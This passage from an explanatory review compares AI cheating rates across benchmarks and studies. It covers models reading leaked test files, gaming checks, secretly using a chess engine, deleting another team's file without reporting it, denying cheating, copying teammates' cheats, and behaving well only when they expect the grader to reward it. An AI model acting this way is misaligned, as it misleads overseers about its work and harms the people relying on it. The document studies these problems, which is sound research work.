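| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column probably overstates how often models cheat deliberately. A note in the folder explains that the files are for checking the tasks, but the text printed in the paper includes no instruction to stay out of the folder. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

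The second column is the most realistic, because a developer can warn against hacks in general but can't name a leak nobody has noticed. Most models still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs, and Gemini opened them more often than without a warning. Even when the instructions told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder's contents, it reasoned that running the scripts inside might still be allowed.

All these rates are lower bounds on cheating as the paper defines it, because the monitor watches only the planted files.

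### One model, many rates

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string by analysing code or breaking into a simulated system. Cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the test software for answers. All five models cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The cheating rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case.

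GPT-5.6 Sol took several of these tests, and its results show how much the rate depends on the test:

| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Gaming the checks on a coding task | at most 2 |
| UK cybersecurity tasks | Breaking the rules or leaving the task's scope | 12.6 |
| Command-line tasks, general warning | Accessing leaked files | 15.9 |
| Command-line tasks, no warning | Accessing leaked files | 34.5 |
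| ImpossibleBench | Passing a test that contradicts the task | 78–100 |

The first and last rows give the range that Roth and colleagues found for four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also rank differently from test to test. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened leaked files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

Instructions may explain part of the very high rate on ImpossibleBench. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used problems from the same benchmark but forbade special-casing the tests and told the model to write "ABORT" if it couldn't complete the task as specified. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in only 7% of cases when it worked alone. But Luna wasn't one of the four models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from differences between models.

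### Are the newest models better?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is therefore broader than gaming a check, though it includes tampering with the scorer.

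| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The test can't show a decline in reward hacking, because it compares the two companies' models with their rivals' models, not with their own earlier ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar story about these results, nevertheless has the summary line "The end of reward hacking?"

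The Google models come closest to a comparison over time. Both Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so the difference may not come from the newer generation. One of the Gemini 4 models also cheated more than twice as much as the other.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI doesn't report how often either model was flagged.

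Sol was also a poor baseline for comparison. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found a higher cheating rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The UK figures don't show a clear improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, because with 475 runs per model, differences of 1 to 3 points could easily be chance. OpenAI's models probably improved between the summer and November, but the evidence comes from separate tests that define cheating differently.

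### A chess test with an unclear rule

A model that rarely games checks on average can still do so very often on a particular task. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated Dean Valentine's chess experiment with GPT-6 Astra. The model was told that the test measured its "ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. It could also run Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. It used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned it in its final answer.

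The prompt didn't explicitly forbid engines, and a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Hoang therefore linked the words "your own ability" to a file that defined them as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The model then played five games without the engine and lost them all, so it followed the clearer rule even though it missed out on the reward.

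Five games is a small sample, since a model that used the engine in 45% of games would avoid it five times in a row about once in 20 attempts. Hoang's later tests give much stronger evidence of a large effect. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten, and each of three short definitions based on reasoning reduced it to none in ten. A definition based on "your own knowledge" reduced it only to three in ten. Hoang had picked these five wordings from 41 after short trials, so the results show that a good wording exists but not that any clarification will work.

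Hoang concludes that tests should separate failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a stated one. In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objects that a user needs to know in advance that a model will do what they meant, and can't try every wording first. Both points are fair. The original result is weak evidence that the model knowingly cheated, but good evidence that its score would mislead anyone who wanted to know how well it plays chess.

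### Seeing another agent cheat

Working alongside other agents also affects how often models game checks. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. About 16,000 of these sessions used GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of code their teammates had submitted. The system usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and "rejected" otherwise.

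| What the GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Only their own task | 7 |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4 |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 |
| An accepted cheat | 94 |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The instructions forbade cheating in every case.

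Vaid considers two explanations, which could both be true. The label may act as permission, which would explain why the bare statement about acceptance raised cheating so much. The record also shows a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

Results differed for other models. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when it contained none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

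Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see its six neighbours' unlabelled code. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

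A warning from an honest agent worked well only if the system had not yet accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated when the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The rates changed in these experiments without any training. A test of one agent working alone can therefore miss most of the cheating that the same model would do in a team. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these don't show how often one would arise in real use.

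### Behaving well for the grader

A model may also avoid cheating because it expects to be penalised for it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, study *reward-seeking*, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically if the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards to tell the two apart.

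The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one coding style and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Teaching only the grader's preference wouldn't have worked, because the model might assume that users wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt was unreliable. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised such a prompt as a test and sided with the user.

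If R is the share of programs that use style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). In each case, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during the run. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

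In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary test in which it expected honesty to score well would therefore have been misleading about its progress. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

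Learning to cheat also seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of GPT-OSS 120B that cheated by modifying its tests. On short Python tasks, the grader's preference shifted that version's choice between two styles by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar version of Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

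Højmark and colleagues don't show that the newest models cheat less only because they expect a grader. Their evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of an older model, and released models also go through safety training. But the concern still applies to current models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

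### Why a lower rate doesn't reveal its cause

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from its pre-training data mix to how it was graded during reinforcement learning. A comparison of two finished models measures the combined effect of these changes. Khalifa and colleagues, by contrast, could trace the cheating in Countdown-Code to a few fine-tuning examples because they changed nothing else.

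Greater ability can also lower the rate. Suppose a model never cheats on tasks it can solve honestly and cheats on half of the others. If it can solve 60% of the tasks in a test, it cheats on 20% of all the tasks. If a later version can solve 96%, it cheats on only 2%, although its tendency to cheat when stuck hasn't changed. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, but both studies with planted loopholes found more hacking on harder tasks.

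To find out whether a stricter training reward made a model more honest, a developer would have to train it twice, changing only the reward, and test both versions on tasks they fail about equally often.
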